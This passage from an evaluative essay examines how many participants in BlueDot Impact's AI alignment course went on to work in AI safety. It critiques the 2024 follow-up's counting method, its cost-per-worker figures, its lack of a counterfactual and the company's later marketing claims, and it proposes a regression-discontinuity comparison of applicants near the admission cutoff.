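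That summer, Ninell ran a more relaxed reading group in Berkeley, California, where many newcomers to AI safety were spending a few months. More than 20 people signed up and split into groups of four to six. Each person had a role for the week's first reading, such as summarising it or finding out more about a confusing idea. Participants agreed not to mention their backgrounds, and Ninell found that they deferred to one another less and questioned more.

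The organisers accepted everyone and did not penalise absence, and attendance fell. It rose again for a two-day retreat, but afterwards the group mostly dissolved, and only two people went on to a project. Ninell concluded that getting less committed people to commit takes a lot of work, and that a more official programme would have kept more of them. But many participants were students going home at the end of summer, so the casual format was probably not the only cause. Most of the facilitators were taking the course for the first time themselves, which left more questions unanswered but let conversations wander freely.

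Universities adapted the material too. *AI Writeup Part 1* describes a semester its author spent on it with a reading group at the University of Virginia, as part of an independent study supervised by Professor Anton Korinek.

The largest adaptation of the course on record was at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports that more than 230 people applied and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups. The organisers found facilitators with experience of AI safety research, many of them doctoral students. They extended the course from seven weeks to ten and lengthened each meeting to two hours, with food, so that participants could do all the reading there. They thought this led to better understanding and livelier discussion than asking people to read beforehand. When a group that met early in the week got little from a text, the organisers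 often replaced it before the later groups met.

Even with expert facilitators and reading time in the meetings, only about 60 of the 130 (46%) were still attending near the end of the semester. That is well below the 71% who attended regularly in summer 2021, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

Dropout was higher at MIT, where the programme had started later and had no office to meet in. The organisers also suspected that fewer people there had joined with friends, and that MIT students might dislike reading groups. They blamed the order of the topics too, because many participants' favourite part was recent work on interpretability, which the groups only reached in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had left.

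## How many participants went on to work in AI safety

About two years after the 2022 round began, BlueDot Impact tried to find out what the 342 people offered places had gone on to do. Erwan published the results in June 2024. By his count, 18 of them were already working on AI safety when the organisers accepted them, and 123 were working on it roughly full-time by 2024, an increase of 105.

### How BlueDot counted

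The team used application forms to establish each participant's starting point. The forms had asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. To find out what participants did later, the team searched their LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It also sent alumni a survey in January 2024.

The application forms are the best part of this method because they recorded applicants' plans before the course began. The baseline therefore doesn't depend on memory, unlike the one in the 2021 survey. The later count is less reliable. Erwan does not define "working on AI safety" or list the jobs, so it is unclear whether, for example, a doctoral student with one paper on interpretability would count. The people who decided such cases worked for the organisation that ran the course and had an interest in a high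 total. But they may also have missed people whose work leaves no public trace, so the total could be too high or too low.

Some readers disliked how BlueDot first presented the result. The title of the LessWrong version, *2022 AI Alignment Course*, at first described participants as "having an impact". One reader objected that working on AI safety and having an impact are different, and found the post too much like marketing to trust. BlueDot changed the wording to "working on AI safety".

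### The published 37%

BlueDot gave the share working in the field as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%. This may be a mistake, or the team may have left out a few people it could not trace. Any total from 329 to 336 would give 37%.

The choice of denominator matters more. Erwan calls the 123 "graduates", but 342 is the number of offers, and without attendance records he could not tell who had finished. If all 123 finished, they make up 45% to 51% of the estimated 240 to 275 people who completed most of the course. But some of them may have left after a week or never attended, and it is hard to credit the course for their careers. BlueDot could avoid this problem with later rounds. Jones reports that 67% of participants attended session 8 in the June 2024 round, down from 71% in March, so a follow-up could separate those who stayed from those who left.

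Treating the increase of 105 as the number of newcomers also assumes that all 18 people already in the field were still there two years later. If any had left, more than 105 of the 123 were new. Erwan doesn't mention any departures.

### The 20 who changed direction and the 85 who had a plan

Of the 105 new workers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had no career plans. Erwan compared those plans with people's later work and survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. He claims only that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

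Separating the two groups makes the follow-up more informative than a single placement rate, because it avoids crediting the course with 85 careers that people had already planned. There are still reasons to doubt the estimate for the other 20. They had no such plans, but they were interested enough to apply to study alignment, unpaid, for several hours a week, and some might have entered the field without the course. They also had a new reason to change direction after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and AI was in the news daily.

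BlueDot does not give the survey's response rate, which matters most for this group because an online search can show that someone works in AI safety but rarely why they took the job. If only a few of the 20 replied, the conclusion about the rest is mostly guesswork.

The estimate could also be too low. Plans often fail, and some of the 85 might have given up or found no job without the course. If that were true of one in five, the course would have added another 17 people. BlueDot has not estimated this number, or how much sooner the course helped the others find work. If it saved each of the 85 three months, it would have added about 21 years of work, roughly what the other 20 people would do in one year.

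### The cost of each new worker

At £440 for each of the 342 people, the round would have cost about £150,000. The cost per new AI safety worker then depends on how many people entered the field because of the course. "Most" of 20 means at least 11, so the table includes 11 as a cautious reading of Erwan's claim. The last column instead assumes that BlueDot calculated the £440 per person using only the 240 to 275 people who probably completed most of the course.

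| New workers credited to the course | Cost per worker if £440 covers all 342 | Cost per worker if £440 covers only 240 to 275 |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | £1,430 | £1,010–£1,150 |
| All 20 who had no such plan | £7,500 | £5,300–£6,050 |
| 11 of the 20 | £13,700 | £9,600–£11,000 |

The first row is too generous because it counts the 85 people with existing plans as if the course had recruited them. The other two rows leave out any help the course gave those 85, so they may overstate the cost of what it achieved. BlueDot doesn't explain what the £440 includes. Paying a facilitator £800 for each of the estimated 57 to 86 groups would have cost £46,000 to £69,000, or 30% to 46% of the larger total. It is unclear whether the rest covers staff salaries and Ngo's work on the curriculum.

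### Who would have entered the field anyway

The follow-up has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many participants would have entered AI safety without the course. Applicants were self-selected, and many were already heading for the field. In the 2021 survey, participants recalled that, on average, they had been more likely than not to pursue an AI safety career even before the course. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* found that the vast majority of 61 respondents from the course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards, though the course itself may have contributed to those plans.

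The field was also growing. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which at a steady pace means it nearly doubled in two years. The same analysis gives annual growth rates of 21% for technical work and about 30% for other work, which imply slower growth of 46% to 69% over two years. Both estimates are rough because they rely largely on team pages, LinkedIn and guesses about how many people at each organisation work on safety. Based on how far the analysis had revised its older figures, one reader suggested that it might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

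On the faster estimate, the field gained about 385 workers in two years, and the 105 from this one round would equal more than a quarter of them. BlueDot may have counted kinds of work that the other analysis left out. But the course was also the best-known introduction to alignment at the time, and many people entering the field would have taken it. In that case, a large number of alumni in AI safety jobs is evidence of the course's popularity among newcomers, but much weaker evidence of its effect on them.

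Bernardi conceded the problem in 2024, writing that people take a course because the topic already interests them, "so you'll never know the counterfactual". A suitable comparison could still give at least a rough estimate of the course's effect on participants as a group, though not on any one of them.

### Following the applicants who just missed out

Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, proposed such a comparison after auditing 17 programmes, including BlueDot. None had published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, recommended a method called regression discontinuity. It would work as follows:

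1. A programme scores its applicants and accepts those above a certain line.
2. Researchers find out what people just above and just below the line are doing 18 months later.
3. If noticeably more of those just above it work in AI safety, the programme probably made the difference, because the two groups were almost alike when they applied.

The method works only if small differences in score mean little, and some evidence suggests this is true. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, one of the two who had done best had first been rated "below average". The study would cost little, since programmes already hold the scores and much of the career information is public. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. Thomas-Walters also recommended publishing the definition of success in advance and having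 someone judge the careers without knowing who had taken part.

The 2022 round would be a poor test. EA Cambridge accepted 342 of 450 applicants (76%), whereas Thomas-Walters assumed that programmes reject most of theirs. Probably fewer than half of the 108 applicants who missed out were close to the cutoff. If the course recruited 20 of the 324 people who were not yet in the field, its effect was about six percentage points. Suppose 30% of those just above the cutoff and 24% of those just below it later worked in AI safety. With 50 people on each side, the margin of error would be about 17 points, nearly three times the effect. A study would need roughly 850 people on each side to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. Thomas-Walters suggested combining data from several programmes for this reason, though BlueDot's later courses may be large enough alone.

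The summer 2021 round would give a fairer but still small comparison. It turned away about 100 people, many of them probably for lack of facilitators. Some may have joined the 2022 round instead, which would make the result less clear. Rejected applicants could also read the curriculum online or join a local group, so the comparison would measure the value of a place on the course but miss whatever people gained from Ngo's readings alone.

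Even a large study of this kind would leave out the strongest applicants, because they were never near the admission cutoff. Someone from ML4Good, another training programme, thought the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both may be right, in which case the average effect near the cutoff would be a poor measure of the programme's overall value.

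The course's effect also depends on who would otherwise have taken the job. If an employer could have hired someone equally good, the course changed who works in AI safety without adding to the field. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else they had considered and what they would have done if the graduate had not applied.

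### BlueDot's claims since 2024

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact advertised that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". BlueDot does not explain what makes a role impactful, which graduates it counted or how it traced them. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of work, and BlueDot now also teaches biosecurity and governance, so the lower percentage does not mean that results have fallen since 2022.

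The 25% claim is hard to accept if it applies to all of BlueDot's alumni. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. In October 2026 BlueDot Impact quoted Erwan as saying that two to three thousand people worked full-time on making AI go well, so BlueDot's graduates would be most of the field. The 25% more likely describes a smaller group, such as people who finished certain recent courses, or includes many jobs outside AI safety.

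BlueDot Impact has also written on a job board that "hundreds of our graduates" work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The 2025 field analysis counted only about 155 people doing safety or governance work at the three organisations, though its numbers for the two companies were probably too low, and all three organisations may have grown since. Many of the graduates may do other work there, and some may have had their jobs before they took the course.

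These claims have weaker support than those in the 2024 follow-up, which at least gave a starting point, a total and a short description of its method. The titles of BlueDot's 2026 blog posts, including those in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), do not suggest a newer study of its graduates' careers.

Thomas-Walters examined what programmes had published and did not measure their effects, so the audit cannot show whether BlueDot's courses work, but it does show that better reporting is possible. MATS reported that 46% of its alumni answered its survey. It also asked how much time the programme had saved them, and 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. AI Safety Camp, which has far less money than BlueDot, commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate.

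A private evaluation of BlueDot may exist. Ryan Kidd of MATS said that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated his programme in detail without publishing the results, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees.
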